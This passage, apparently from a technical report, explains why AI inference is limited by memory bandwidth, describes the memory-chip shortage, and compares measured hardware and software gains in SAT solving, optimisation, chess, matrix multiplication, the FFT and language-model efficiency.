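The user gets at most 105 tokens per second, and the arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time.

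Gholami and colleagues measured this effect on an Intel server processor by comparing BERT-Base, which processes all the tokens of a text together, with GPT-2, which generates them one by one. The two models have nearly the same design and need similar amounts of arithmetic, but GPT-2 took much longer at every text length they tried, because it had to read its parameters again for each token.

An operator can close the gap by serving many users at once, which is called batching. The chip reads each parameter once and uses it to calculate the next token for every user in the batch. With 8-bit parameters, it performs two operations per user for each byte it reads, so 156 users bring the intensity to the threshold of 312. Each user still gets 105 tokens per second, for a total of about 16,400. Adding more users beyond that point reduces each user's speed without raising the total.

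Real systems don't reach either limit exactly, so they face the trade-off much earlier. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* describe one configuration in which raising the speed for each user from about 25 to 260 tokens per second cut each GPU's total output from about 5,900 to 200 tokens per second. Fast replies are expensive mainly because fewer users share each read of the model from memory.

Training doesn't have this problem because all the tokens of the training text are available from the start, so the chip can process thousands of them each time it reads the parameters. The same is true when a model processes a user's prompt. The number of operations is therefore a reasonable measure of the computing resources needed for training, but it can badly understate those needed to generate text.

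### How stored context reopens the gap

The calculation for 156 users left out the text already in each user's conversation. In the attention step, the model compares a new token with every earlier one, using two lists of numbers for each earlier token, called its key and its value. Recalculating these lists at every step would waste much arithmetic, so the system stores them in the KV cache.

How To Scale Your Model gives the dimensions for Meta's Llama 3 70B. The model has 80 layers, and each layer stores 8 keys and 8 values per token, each 128 numbers long. That makes 2 × 8 × 128 × 80 = 163,840 numbers, or about 164 kilobytes per token at 8 bits. On the TPU v7, the parameters leave 122 GB free for caches. Before generating each token, the chip must read the parameters and all the caches, which gives these limits:

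| Text per user, tokens | Cache per user | Users served at once | Tokens per second for each | Tokens per second in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | – | 156 | 105 | 16,400 |
| 8,192 | 1.3 GB | 90 | 39 | 3,500 |
| 32,768 | 5.4 GB | 22 | 39 | 860 |
| 131,072 | 21.5 GB | 5 | 42 | 210 |

In the last three rows, the chip runs out of memory before it has enough users to keep its arithmetic units busy. Spreading the model over more chips would make room for more users, but batching can't fix the bandwidth problem because every user has a different cache, so the chip can't share one read among them. In this model, eight parts of the attention step use each stored number, which comes to 16 operations per byte regardless of the number of users, well below the threshold of 312.

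Long texts don't always make memory the bottleneck, however. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Epoch AI's Gradient Updates, 2026) modelled Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters, on racks of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips. While the model writes replies, operators can use idle arithmetic units to read other users' prompts. A rack run this way reaches its arithmetic limit at about 870 simultaneous users with prompts of 8,000 tokens and replies of 1,000, but at only 130 with prompts of 25,000 tokens, because the arithmetic of attention grows with the square of the prompt's length.

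Agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps, bring the problem back. At each step the model receives the whole history plus a small addition. The system has already cached the history, so it has little new arithmetic to do, but it still has to read the entire cache for every token it writes. The caches of long agent sessions also strain the capacity of HBM, and operators move them to ordinary DRAM or solid-state drives between steps, according to SemiAnalysis.

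### Software that moves less data

Programmers have responded with methods that reduce memory traffic, often by doing extra arithmetic. The best known is FlashAttention, which Tri Dao and colleagues published in 2022. Ordinary attention calculates a score for every pair of tokens, writes the table of scores to memory, reads it back to turn the scores into weights, and then reads the weights to combine the values. For a text of 32,768 tokens, the table has about a billion entries, and each layer computes many such tables.

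FlashAttention never writes the table out. It loads a small block of keys and values into on-chip memory, calculates the scores for that block and adds the result to a running answer. Turning scores into weights requires dividing by a sum over the whole text, which isn't known until the last block, so the program keeps a running sum and rescales the partial answer as each block comes in. The result is the same as the ordinary method's, apart from rounding. In a test on GPT-2, Dao and colleagues found that FlashAttention did 13% more arithmetic than the ordinary method but moved only a ninth as much data and ran almost six times as fast. MLC's *What Makes a Kernel Fast* recommends the same approach, combining steps and reusing data while it is on the chip, for any program limited by memory bandwidth.

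Model designers have also made the cache smaller. The attention step in Llama 3 70B has 64 parts, called heads, that each search the earlier text for something different. In the original Transformer every head has its own keys and values, but in Llama groups of eight heads share them, which makes the cache an eighth of the size. Kimi K2.6 instead stores a compressed summary of each token's keys and values. According to Epoch AI's Gradient Updates, its cache takes about 33 kilobytes per token, a fifth of Llama's, although Kimi has 14 times as many parameters. This method requires three to four times as much arithmetic in the attention step when the model writes.

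Quantization, or storing numbers with fewer bits, reduces both kinds of traffic. Gholami and colleagues report that developers can fairly easily cut a finished model to 4 bits per number with minimal loss of accuracy, but going lower is harder. At 4 bits, the 70-billion-parameter model would occupy 35 GB, and a single user could get 210 tokens per second instead of 105. A batch of 78 users would be enough to reach the arithmetic limit.

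In speculative decoding, a small draft model guesses several tokens ahead and the large model checks all the guesses in one pass. Each correct guess saves a full read of the large model's parameters, while a wrong one wastes only arithmetic capacity that would otherwise sit idle. Epoch AI's Gradient Updates estimates the gain at about threefold for generating text and 1.6- to 2-fold when reading prompts is included.

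These savings reduce the hardware needed to run a model of a given ability. They don't appear in training compute, so measures of software efficiency based on training compute don't include them.

### Measuring capacity for agents

Peak speed is thus a poor guide to how much work the world's AI chips can do. In November 2026 Epoch AI introduced the Inference Performance Index, which estimates how many agent requests a chip can serve at once from its arithmetic speed, memory and connections to other chips. The index's first result, summarised on Epoch AI's *AI chips* page, was that capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

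The Russian news report *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) says that the total capacity of all AI chips sold to date grew 4.6-fold between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, with a 90% range of 4.2 to 5.1. Each simulated request in the test has 262,000 tokens already in the cache and adds about 1,000 new ones, which favors chips with a lot of fast memory. Nvidia's GB300 scores eight times as high as its older H200. The Blackwell generation, which includes the GB300, supplied about 73% of the agent capacity in mid-2026 but only 50% of the peak computing speed.

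The index describes what the hardware could do with ideal software. When Epoch AI checked it against the model Kimi K3, the GB300 produced about half the predicted output. That shortfall is plausible, because the earlier Gradient Updates model matched 111 real test runs only with hardware speeds set to 65% of peak arithmetic speed and 30% of peak bandwidth. The index's growth rate may be more accurate than its level if software falls short by a similar factor on old and new chips. Epoch AI expects growth to slow, partly because the index rises only 2.2-fold from the GB300 to the Rubin generation.

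The combined memory bandwidth of AI chips has been growing 4.1-fold a year and their combined computing speed 3.4-fold, according to Epoch AI's Gradient Updates. This reverses the long-run pattern, in which computing speed grew faster than bandwidth. Chip companies achieved the growth in bandwidth largely by buying more and faster high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Epoch AI puts the total bandwidth of all AI chips shipped since 2022 at about 70 million terabytes per second.

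### The memory shortage

Memory has become the most expensive part of an AI chip. Epoch AI estimates that memory's share of component costs at Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon rose from 52% at the start of 2024 to 63% at the end of 2025, while the processor silicon's share stayed at 13–14%. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for these chips, and all three had effectively sold out by May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026).

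HBM uses the same silicon wafers as ordinary DRAM, so the shortage has spread to phones and PCs. A Samsung executive expected HBM to take nearly 30% of DRAM production in 2027, up from 20% in 2026, according to Engadget's *There is no end in sight for the GPU supply problem*. *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad* (Herbst, 2026) reports that the contract price of a standard 2-gigabyte DRAM chip rose from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026. Manufacturers have barely increased supply in response. In the third quarter of 2026, DRAM revenue was 369% higher than a year earlier, but bits shipped rose only about 4%, according to TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*. These figures imply that the average price per bit rose about 4.5-fold.

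While the shortage lasts, a dollar buys less memory each year, and price-performance estimates based on peak speed miss much of the effect. SK Hynix says the shortage will continue until 2030, and the head of the Taiwanese memory company Team Group doesn't expect supply to meet demand before the second half of 2028. Both companies profit from high prices and from customers who sign long contracts early. Willy Shih of Harvard Business School expects new factories to reach volume production in late 2027 or 2028, and Herbst cites Shih's warning that every earlier memory boom ended when the new supply arrived.

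## Old and new software run on old and new machines

Chip speeds and prices indicate what a machine can do, but users benefit only as far as their software can exploit it. Researchers can separate the gains from hardware and software by running old and new programs on both old and new machines. Moving the old program to the new machine shows the gain from hardware alone, and running the new program on the old machine shows the gain from software alone.

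### SAT solvers

Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, ran old and new software on old and new machines to solve the satisfiability problem, or SAT. A SAT problem is a list of conditions on yes-or-no variables. The program must find values that meet every condition or show that none exist. With 266 variables there are about 10⁸⁰ combinations, so the program has to rule out nearly all of them without trying each one.

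In the early 1990s, the leading solvers guessed a value for one variable, worked out what followed, and went back a step after each contradiction. Later solvers also work out which guesses caused the contradiction and add a condition that forbids that combination for the rest of the search. Donald Knuth has written plain versions of both methods in the same style. On a 2019 machine, his version of the older method solved 4 of the 200 test problems, and his version of the newer one solved 98.

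Fichte and colleagues' main comparison used three solvers released between 1996 and 2003 and three released between 2016 and 2019. The old machine had a 467-megahertz Pentium III from 1999, and the new one had 3-gigahertz Intel Xeon processors. Each solver had 15 minutes and 512 megabytes of memory per problem. The table gives the average number of problems solved, out of 200.

| | 1999 machine | 2019 machine |
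|---|---|---|
| Solvers from 1996–2003 | 53 | 80 |
| Solvers from 2016–2019 | 94 | 191 |

New hardware alone increased the number of problems solved by 27, and new software alone increased it by 41. Together they added 138, about twice the sum of the separate gains. The Shapley method attributes 55% of the increase to software and 45% to hardware. But if a problem counts as solved when at least one of the three solvers in a group solves it, old solvers on the new machine and new solvers on the old machine tie at 124.

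The gain from the new machine varied widely between programs. The 2003 solver siege solved 37 problems on the old machine and 93 on the new one, while the 1996 solver Grasp went only from 73 to 76. MapleSat19, which won the 2019 SAT Race, solved the most problems of any solver on the new machine, 195, but the fewest of the three modern solvers on the old machine, 77. Fichte and colleagues suspect that its developers had tuned it closely to modern processors. If so, part of the apparent software gain depends on running the software on modern hardware.

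The test also left out much of the hardware progress since 2005, because all the solvers use a single core. A different set of problems could also have changed the result. Fichte and colleagues chose problems from competitions held in 2009 and 2012, partly because both generations of solver could make some progress on them.

### Linear and mixed-integer programming

The number of problems solved within a time limit doesn't measure how much faster a program became. In *Progress in mathematical programming solvers from 2001 to 2020*, Thorsten Koch and colleagues (2022) estimated speedups directly for two kinds of planning problem. In linear programming, the computer chooses quantities, such as how much of each product a factory should make, to get the best total within a set of limits. Mixed-integer programming is much harder and requires some of the quantities to be whole numbers, such as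 the number of warehouses to open. The last column below converts the average factors into a share on a logarithmic scale.

| Problem type | Hardware | Algorithms | Total speedup | Algorithms' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 20× | 9× | 180× | 42% |
| Mixed-integer | 20× | 50× | 1,000× | 57% |

A mixed-integer solver starts by ignoring the whole-number requirement. If the best answer comes out as 3.4 warehouses, the solver splits the problem into one case with at most three and another with at least four. It then drops any case that can't beat the best whole-number answer found so far. Developers have added many refinements, including "cutting planes", extra limits that exclude fractional answers but no whole-number ones. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), no single technique explains the gains. The paper puts the combined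 effect of hardware and algorithms since the early 2000s at between a thousandfold and a millionfold.

Koch and colleagues warn that their averages vary widely and considerably understate the progress in algorithms. Current solvers finish in seconds many problems that the old ones could not finish in any reasonable time. An average speedup can't include these problems because the old solvers have no finishing time to compare.

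Other estimates are far higher. *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015) cites a 780,000-fold speedup for mixed-integer solvers between 1991 and 2015, excluding hardware effects. That is 76% a year, compared with about 23% for Koch and colleagues' factor of 50. The higher figure also covers the 1990s, and the choice of problems may explain some of the remaining difference. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) notes that for one 21-year series on the commercial solvers CPLEX and Gurobi, the chief executive of Gurobi designed the benchmark and did the analysis, and had a reason to show large gains. The scoring also biased the estimated gains downward, because an old solver that ran out of time got the time limit as its score, however much longer it would have needed.

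### Chess programs on slower processors

In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, a supercomputer with 30 processors and 480 custom chess chips, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. *Measuring hardware overhang* estimates how little hardware a later program would have needed to play that well. The experiments used Stockfish 8, a program that searches ahead through many positions and scores each one with a hand-written formula. They simulated slower processors by limiting the number of positions Stockfish could search per game. They then estimated its rating at each speed from about 10,000 simulated matches against slowed-down copies of itself and a series of older programs.

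Stockfish reached Kasparov's rating of about 2850 at 68 million instructions per second. A 100-megahertz Intel 486, a desktop processor from 1994, runs about 70 million, so an ordinary desktop computer with the right program could have matched the world champion three years before Deep Blue did. At its largest, the modern program's advantage equaled a 100- to 1,000-fold increase in computing power, or a little over ten years of hardware progress. The advantage was smaller on the slowest machines, which can't search far with any algorithm.

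This estimate uses simulated old machines rather than a real 486 running Stockfish. The conversion from positions to processor speed relies on old benchmarks, with an error of perhaps 20%, which is small next to a factor of 100. Memory is a bigger concern, because the simulated old machines had as much of it as the modern one. The experiments also didn't include an old program on a new machine, so unlike the SAT test, they can't show how much of the improvement came from hardware and how much from software.

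Neural chess programs lose more strength on old hardware than conventional ones do. Leela Chess Zero, which scores positions with a neural network, would reach a rating of about 3000 on a 200-megahertz Pentium, and Stockfish 8 needs about half the computing power to reach the same rating. Stockfish 8 scores positions with a formula that needs only simple integer arithmetic, which any processor can do. Leela passes each position through a large network and depends on a GPU to do the multiplications in parallel. A 1990s processor does only a few at a time, and a large enough network would not fit in its memory.

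### Wirth's law

Developers of SAT solvers and chess programs compete on speed, but most programmers don't. In 1995 the computer scientist Niklaus Wirth complained that software was getting slower more rapidly than hardware was getting faster. The claim is now called Wirth's law, though it is a complaint and not a measured law. Examples are easy to find. In 2017 the programmer Dan Luu timed the delay between pressing a key and seeing the letter on the screen, and got about 30 milliseconds on an Apple IIe from 1983 and about 200 on a new Windows desktop. Keyboards and displays cause part of that delay.

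Hackaday's *Surviving The RAM Apocalypse With Software Optimizations* (2025) largely blames abstraction, the layers of software that hide the hardware from the programmer. Java programs, for instance, run on a virtual machine, which is a program that imitates a computer. These layers take up memory as well as time. According to SIGARCH, a professional group for computer architects, a Python integer occupies 24 bytes, compared with 4 for a plain integer, because Python stores the number's type and other bookkeeping with it. A cache can therefore hold only a sixth as many Python integers as plain ones.

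Leiserson (2018), in the MIT lecture *Introduction & Matrix Multiplication*, calls performance "the currency of computing", which programmers can trade for properties such as reliability, portability and ease of maintenance.

### One multiplication, nine programs

Software can run far more slowly than its hardware allows. *There's plenty of room at the Top* (Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates this with a program that multiplies two matrices. Rewriting four lines of Python in C made the program 47 times as fast, and fitting it to the processor made it 62,806 times as fast as the original, according to Mytton in *Paper notes*. Leiserson goes through a slightly different version step by step in the lecture. Each matrix has 4,096 rows and columns, so the textbook method needs 2 × 4,096³, or about 137 billion, operations. The machine has 18 cores and a peak speed of 836 billion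 operations per second. The times below come from the full table in a later edition of the lecture by FastCode (2024).

| Program | Time, seconds | Speedup over previous row | Share of peak speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 21,042 | – | 0.001% |
| Java | 2,387 | 8.8× | 0.007% |
| C | 1,156 | 2.1× | 0.014% |
| Loops in a better order | 178 | 6.5× | 0.09% |
| Compiler set to optimise | 55 | 3.3× | 0.3% |
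| All 18 cores | 3.04 | 18× | 5.4% |
| Work divided into blocks | 1.30 | 2.3× | 13% |
| Vector instructions | 0.70 | 1.9× | 23% |
| Hand-written vector instructions | 0.39 | 1.8× | 42% |

Python is slow because its interpreter decodes each statement again every time it runs, and the innermost statement here runs 69 billion times. Java translates the parts that run often into machine code while the program is running, and C translates the whole program beforehand.

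The fourth program does the same calculations as the third in a different order. The computer stores a matrix row by row and fetches data from memory in pieces of 64 bytes, enough for eight numbers. The original loops go down the columns of the second matrix, so they use only one number from each piece before fetching another. The reordered loops go along the rows and use all eight. The share of data requests that reached main memory fell from 7.7% to 1%.

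Using 18 cores made the program 18 times faster, but only because the programmer divided the work in the right place. Splitting the outermost loop gave each core a large job and cut the running time to about three seconds. Splitting an inner loop instead raised the running time to 532 seconds, ten times as long as on one core, because the cores had to coordinate repeatedly for tiny jobs.

Working in blocks further reduces memory traffic. Calculating one row of the answer, which has 4,096 entries, takes about 16.8 million memory accesses. Calculating a 64 × 64 block, which also has 4,096 entries, takes about 530,000, because the program uses each number 64 times after fetching it. The last two steps use instructions that handle several numbers at once.

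All nine programs do the same 137 billion operations, so a count of operations would show no progress. A factor of about 60 in the 53,000-fold gain comes from the cores and vector instructions, which benefit only programs that use them.

The final program already reaches 42% of the machine's peak speed, so further tuning of the same method could make it at most 2.4 times faster. Large AI training runs already reach 20% to 60% of peak, so they have no similar 53,000-fold speedup left to gain from tuning. Researchers write much of their code in Python, but the Python only calls matrix routines that specialists have already tuned in this way.

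### Uneven progress across problems

Better algorithms reduce the number of operations needed, by an amount that depends on the problem. For *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, Yash Sherry and Neil Thompson (2021) surveyed 113 algorithm families, using textbooks and research papers going back to the 1940s. A family consists of the successive methods for one problem, such as sorting a list. They used the formula for each method's number of steps to calculate how fast the family had improved for inputs of a given size, then compared that with the growth in processor speed.

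Around half the algorithm families had barely improved, even for large inputs. Another 14% had improved by more than 1,000% a year, because someone had replaced a method whose running time grows exponentially with one whose running time grows much more slowly. The share of families that improved faster than hardware was 18% for inputs of a thousand items, 30% for a million and 43% for a billion.

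In 2026, researchers presented a faster algorithm for the four-colour problem, which is to colour any flat map with four colours so that no two neighbouring regions match. With ten times as many regions, the new algorithm takes about ten times as long and the previous one about 100 times as long, according to ScienceAlert's *A Famous 174-Year-Old Math Problem Just Got Its Fastest Possible Solution*. The new algorithm's advantage therefore grows about tenfold with every tenfold increase in the number of regions.

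Such formulas usually cover the worst case, which may tell users little about their own problems. Port reports in *OpenAI tehisaru kummutas eksponentsiaalse aja hüpoteesi* that in October 2026 OpenAI disproved the exponential time hypothesis, the long-held assumption that SAT takes time exponential in the number of variables. The solvers that Fichte and colleagues tested had been solving large practical problems for years while theorists still believed the hypothesis.

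### The new limit for the Fourier transform

A result from November 2026 makes it possible to calculate how much further the fast Fourier transform (FFT), a very common algorithm, can be improved. The Fourier transform converts n samples of a signal, such as a sound recording, into the strengths of its component frequencies. Calculating each frequency separately takes about n² operations. The FFT, which James Cooley and John Tukey published in 1965, reuses intermediate results across frequencies and takes about n log₂ n operations. For a billion samples, log₂ n is about 30, so the FFT needs about 30 billion operations instead of 10¹⁸, or about 33 million times fewer.

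In October 2026 OpenAI posted a Fourier transform algorithm that takes n (log n)^(1−ε) operations, where ε is 10⁻¹³. Cook (2026), in *Faster Fourier Transform*, called it amazing but of no practical value for now. At a billion samples, the formula implies a saving of about a hundredth of one operation compared with n log n.

The November result is much stronger. OpenAI proved that the minimum is about n × √(log n) operations, in a proof that the Lean proof checker has verified, as Maier (2026), in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*, describes. The theorem applies to linear circuits. In this model, each step takes two values that are already available, multiplies them by constants and adds the results, and the cost is the number of steps. Constant factors aside, the largest possible gain over the FFT is

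(n log n) ÷ (n √(log n)) = √(log n)

which for a billion samples is √30, or about 5.5. For a million samples it is about 4.5.

Constant factors could easily cancel this gain. The proof gives no explicit constant for the new method. If that constant is ten times the FFT's, the new method is faster only when √(log n) is more than 10, which requires more than 2¹⁰⁰ samples, or about 10³⁰.

Memory traffic could cancel a 5.5-fold speedup in arithmetic even if the constants were equal. A standard FFT does about 5 ordinary operations per sample in each of its 30 stages, or 150 billion in all for a billion samples. An H100 can do about 67 trillion 32-bit operations per second outside its matrix units, so the arithmetic takes 2.2 milliseconds. At 8 bytes per sample, reading the samples and writing the results once each moves 16 billion bytes, which takes 4.8 milliseconds at 3.35 trillion bytes per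 second. Memory is already the bottleneck, so doing the arithmetic 5.5 times as fast would save no time. A real program spends even longer moving data, because a billion samples don't fit on the chip and it has to go through them more than once.

Programmers have gained more by fitting the old algorithm to the hardware. In *FlashFFTConv*, Fu, Kumbong and colleagues (2023) reorganised an FFT-based calculation so that a GPU's matrix units could do much of the work. It ran up to 7.9 times as fast as the version in PyTorch, a standard AI library, with no change to the n log n formula. More generally, Chellappa, Franchetti and Püschel say in *How To Write Fast Numerical Code* that straightforward programs that minimise the number of operations are often at least ten times slower than the best ones.

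Linear programming had a similar history. The ellipsoid method guarantees that the running time won't grow exponentially, but nobody has made it run well in practice. *The Mathematics of László Lovász* (2023) recounts how researchers gave up that guarantee, returned to versions of the older simplex method, and got astonishing results.

The same caution applies to matrix multiplication, the operation that matters most for AI. The textbook method for multiplying two n × n matrices takes about n³ steps. Kasanmascheff's *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication* explains that OpenAI proved in October and November 2026 that the best possible exponent is 2.25. For the 4,096-wide matrices in Leiserson's example, n³ is 512 times n^2.25. But these formulas also omit constant factors, and Zvi's *New Math from OpenAI* relays the assessment that no one has yet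 found a case in which the new method is faster in practice.

### Learned systems

The four-way test works for SAT because both generations of solver attempt the same problems and anyone can check the answers. For many language model tasks, such as explaining a legal contract, no program from 1999 could make a useful attempt on any machine, and no machine from 1999 could run the model at a useful speed. Three of the four combinations would score zero. The Shapley method would then give hardware and software 50% each, regardless of how much either had improved.

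The chess experiments also leave out the computing used to develop the programs, so even new software running on an old machine benefits from a lot of new hardware. Leela Chess Zero can play on a simulated Pentium only because its developers had already trained the network on modern chips. Stockfish depends on new hardware too, though to a lesser extent, because its developers test proposed changes in millions of games on volunteers' computers.

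Training data also complicates the comparison for AI models, because SAT solvers and FFTs have no equivalent. A newer model may do better because its developers collected better text, and researchers can't detect that by running the finished model on another machine. They can repeat the training with old and new methods, but they then have to decide which data each method gets and what level of performance counts as a match.

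## Statistical estimates from past AI models

Researchers can use published records of past models to estimate how fast software efficiency grows, without retraining those models. They need each model's release date, its training compute and its score on a test that both old and new models have taken. Companies often keep the compute secret, and few tests stay informative for long, so there are few usable records.

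One way to estimate the rate of algorithmic progress is to pick a score, find the models that reached it with less compute than any before them, and fit a line to their compute over time. The other is to fit a single formula to all the models, regardless of score, with the date as an input.

### Image recognition

*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI, measures how much less computation later networks needed to match the accuracy of AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the current wave of interest in neural networks in 2012. AlexNet's top five guesses included the right label 79.1% of the time on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Hernandez and Brown trained later networks from open-source code and counted the operations each one needed to reach that accuracy. EfficientNet, from 2019, needed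 44 times fewer than AlexNet, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. Moore's law would have given an 11-fold gain over the same period. EfficientNet needed 22 times fewer passes through the training images and half as many operations per pass.

The figure of 44 depends on some small choices. AlexNet reached 78.8% accuracy after 62 of its 90 training passes, and if its developers had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold. The gain also varies by task; in translation, a Transformer matched a network from three years earlier with 61 times less compute. Hernandez and Brown also thought their method understated progress, because a count that starts with AlexNet leaves out whatever compute AlexNet saved over earlier methods.

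Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, found that the estimated rate of progress depends heavily on the accuracy target. They estimated that the compute needed for 60% accuracy (counting only the top guess) halved every 7.7 months, while the compute needed for 88% halved every 20 days, because old methods would need vastly more compute to reach the higher target.

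They therefore fitted a formula to the published results of many networks, in which accuracy depends on effective compute and effective data. Both rise with the calendar year as well as with the amounts actually used. They estimated the rate of software progress by comparing the effect of one year with the effect of more compute. Their central estimate was that the compute needed to reach a given accuracy halved every nine months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months. Almost all of the gain came from better use of compute, and they found no clear improvement in the use of data.

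Erdil and Besiroglu also used Shapley values to divide the credit for improved accuracy. Algorithms received 71% of the credit for the improvement from AlexNet to ResNeXt-101, but only 25% for the later improvement from ResNeXt-101 to BiT-L, where most of the credit went to larger amounts of compute and data.

### A scaling law that improves every year

Ho and colleagues applied the same approach to language models. They collected results for more than 400 models from about 200 papers and their own tests. Of these, 231 models from 2012 to 2023 had all the information the analysis needed. The tests measured how well each model predicted text from Wikipedia articles and the Penn Treebank, an older collection of English text. The score is the loss, which is lower when a model gives a higher probability to the token that comes next.

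Their starting point was a scaling law, a fitted formula that predicts a model's loss from its size and training data:

loss = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, and the other letters are constants to estimate. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the training text grows. Ho and colleagues then let both terms shrink with time as well, where t is the number of years since a reference date:

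loss = A × e^(−at) ÷ N^α + B × e^(−bt) ÷ D^β

They left out E because their records were too noisy to estimate it, and found that including it made little difference to the estimated rate of progress.

In the central estimates, β = 0.040, so doubling the training data lowers the data term by 2.7%. The estimate for b is 0.036, so one year of software progress lowers the same term by 3.5%, as much as 1.3 doublings of the data. For the parameter term, α = 0.068 and a = 0.004, so a year of progress is equivalent to less than a tenth of a doubling of the parameters. Training compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, so the doublings add up to about 1.4 a year, and the compute requirement halves every 8.7 months. Repeating the fit on resampled data gave a median of 8.4 months and a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months, which Ho and colleagues round to 8 months and 5 to 14 months.

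The formula predicted the loss of models held out of the fit fairly well, accounting for about 91% of the variation. The ten best of around 90 versions tested together gave a median of 7.8 months, with an interval of 1.5 to 17.6. The split between a and b is much less certain than the overall rate. Neither number is clearly different from zero on its own, because a fit with a higher value for one has a lower value for the other. The formula also can't distinguish a better algorithm from better training text, since either lowers the loss for a given number of tokens.

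At this rate, the ten years from the start of 2014 to the end of 2023 contain a little over 14 halvings, which gives the 22,000-fold total. Small differences in the rate compound over ten years, so the total would be about 340-fold at the slow end of the confidence interval and more than 100 million-fold at the fast end. No pair of models in the records shows a gain as large as 10,000-fold. Ho and colleagues warn that their work gives no good evidence that a tiny model trained with every modern method can match a huge one, partly because some methods help only at large scale.

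Epoch AI estimated the effect of one invention, the Transformer, by adding a term for it to the formula. The estimate was a 7.2-fold reduction in compute, with an interval of 3.3 to 46, equivalent to nearly two years of average progress. Epoch AI separately calculated that the scaling law in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, which recommends smaller models and more training text than developers had been using, was equivalent to another 8 to 16 months of progress.

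### Why the share of algorithms fell

Using Shapley values, Ho and colleagues attribute 60% to 95% of the improvement in prediction between two models to physical compute and 5% to 40% to algorithms. Compute's share is lower on the logarithmic scale, at 58%. The Shapley shares depend on which two models are compared, and they count additional training text as part of compute.

| From | To | Credit to algorithms |
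|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network, 2012 | LSTM, 2016 | 41% |
| Recurrent network, 2012 | GPT-3 | 19% |
| Transformer, 2018 | GPT-2, 2019 | 5% |
| Transformer, 2018 | GPT-3 | 7% |

Algorithms may have improved as fast after 2018 as before. Tamay Besiroglu, who co-led the work, told MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, that algorithms had probably improved at a roughly constant rate while compute grew much faster. When the team allowed the rate to change at a chosen year, the estimated rate after that year was usually slightly higher, if anything.

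### Whether better laboratories use more compute

The formula assumes that all laboratories in a given year have equally good software. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) shows that this assumption can seriously distort the result.

Suppose that in any given year, the laboratories with the best methods also use the most data. Better methods and more data both lower their models' loss, but only the data appears in the formula, so the fit overstates the value of extra data. A year of software progress then seems to be worth fewer doublings of data, and the estimated rate of progress is too low. If the laboratories with the best methods use less data, the estimated rate is too high.

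Either pattern is plausible. A company that is good at collecting and processing data may also be good at designing algorithms. But a company with much better algorithms may be able to release the leading model without an enormous training run, while its rival needs a larger one to make up for worse algorithms.

Whitfill simulated the problem using the real dates and dataset sizes from Ho and colleagues' records. He set the true rate of progress in using data at 45% a year, varied each model's software quality at random, and ran the fit 1,000 times for each degree of correlation between quality and data. The fit gave an average rate of 16.5% a year when the correlation was 0.5 and 93% when it was −0.5. Whitfill cautions that the exact size of these errors depends on how much he assumed software quality to vary.

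Some evidence suggests that the estimated rate of progress is too high. In controlled experiments, where every model uses the same methods and selection can't occur, β is about 0.37, whereas Ho and colleagues estimated it at 0.04. The rate of progress in using data is b ÷ β, so using 0.37 instead of 0.04 makes it about nine times slower. If that correction applied to the whole rate, the compute requirement would halve every six years instead of every eight months.

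Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, because the two values of β could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues had already noticed the gap and attributed it to the size of the models in their records, most of which used between 4 × 10¹⁷ and 10²² operations, a range in which scaling laws with quite different exponents look alike. Selection would also have to be very strong to explain the gap alone. A laboratory with twice as much data as its rivals in the same year would need methods that got only about 54% as much out of each token, since (2 × 0.54)^0.37 is about 2^0.04. This seems unlikely to have held on average across more than 200 models, so the true overstatement from selection is probably well below ninefold, if there is one.

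Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, related benchmark scores to training compute for about 7,000 saved versions of models from 2022 to 2026. Larger samples like this one reduce random noise but not the bias Whitfill described. Removing that bias requires experiments, or an event that changed how much compute laboratories used without affecting their algorithms.

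### Catching up with earlier models

Ho and colleagues' estimate covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Since 2023, much of the improvement has come from post-training, which includes teaching a model to follow instructions and to reason. Aaron Scher's estimate for the MIRI Technical Governance Team, which he made by drawing lines through data on past models, includes both stages.

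Scher took training compute from Epoch AI's database and scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each level of the index (5, 10, 15 and so on), he found the first model to reach it and every later model that reached it with less compute than any before. He then fitted a line to those models on a logarithmic scale to estimate how fast the required compute fell. The median across the levels was a 16-fold fall per year. An average weighted by how much he trusted each level was 57-fold per year, which he rounds to 60.

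Each line is fitted to only two to eight models. The rate was 2.1-fold a year at level 50 and 30,000-fold a year at level 45. xAI's Grok 3 was the first model in the records to reach level 45, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with much less compute. This gap arose because xAI had used a lot of compute for the result it got, not because the world's software improved that much in a week. Epoch AI gives an even more extreme example, in which GPT-5 roughly matched Grok 4 with a fifth of the compute a month after Grok 4's release. As a yearly rate, that would be 5¹², or about 244 million-fold.

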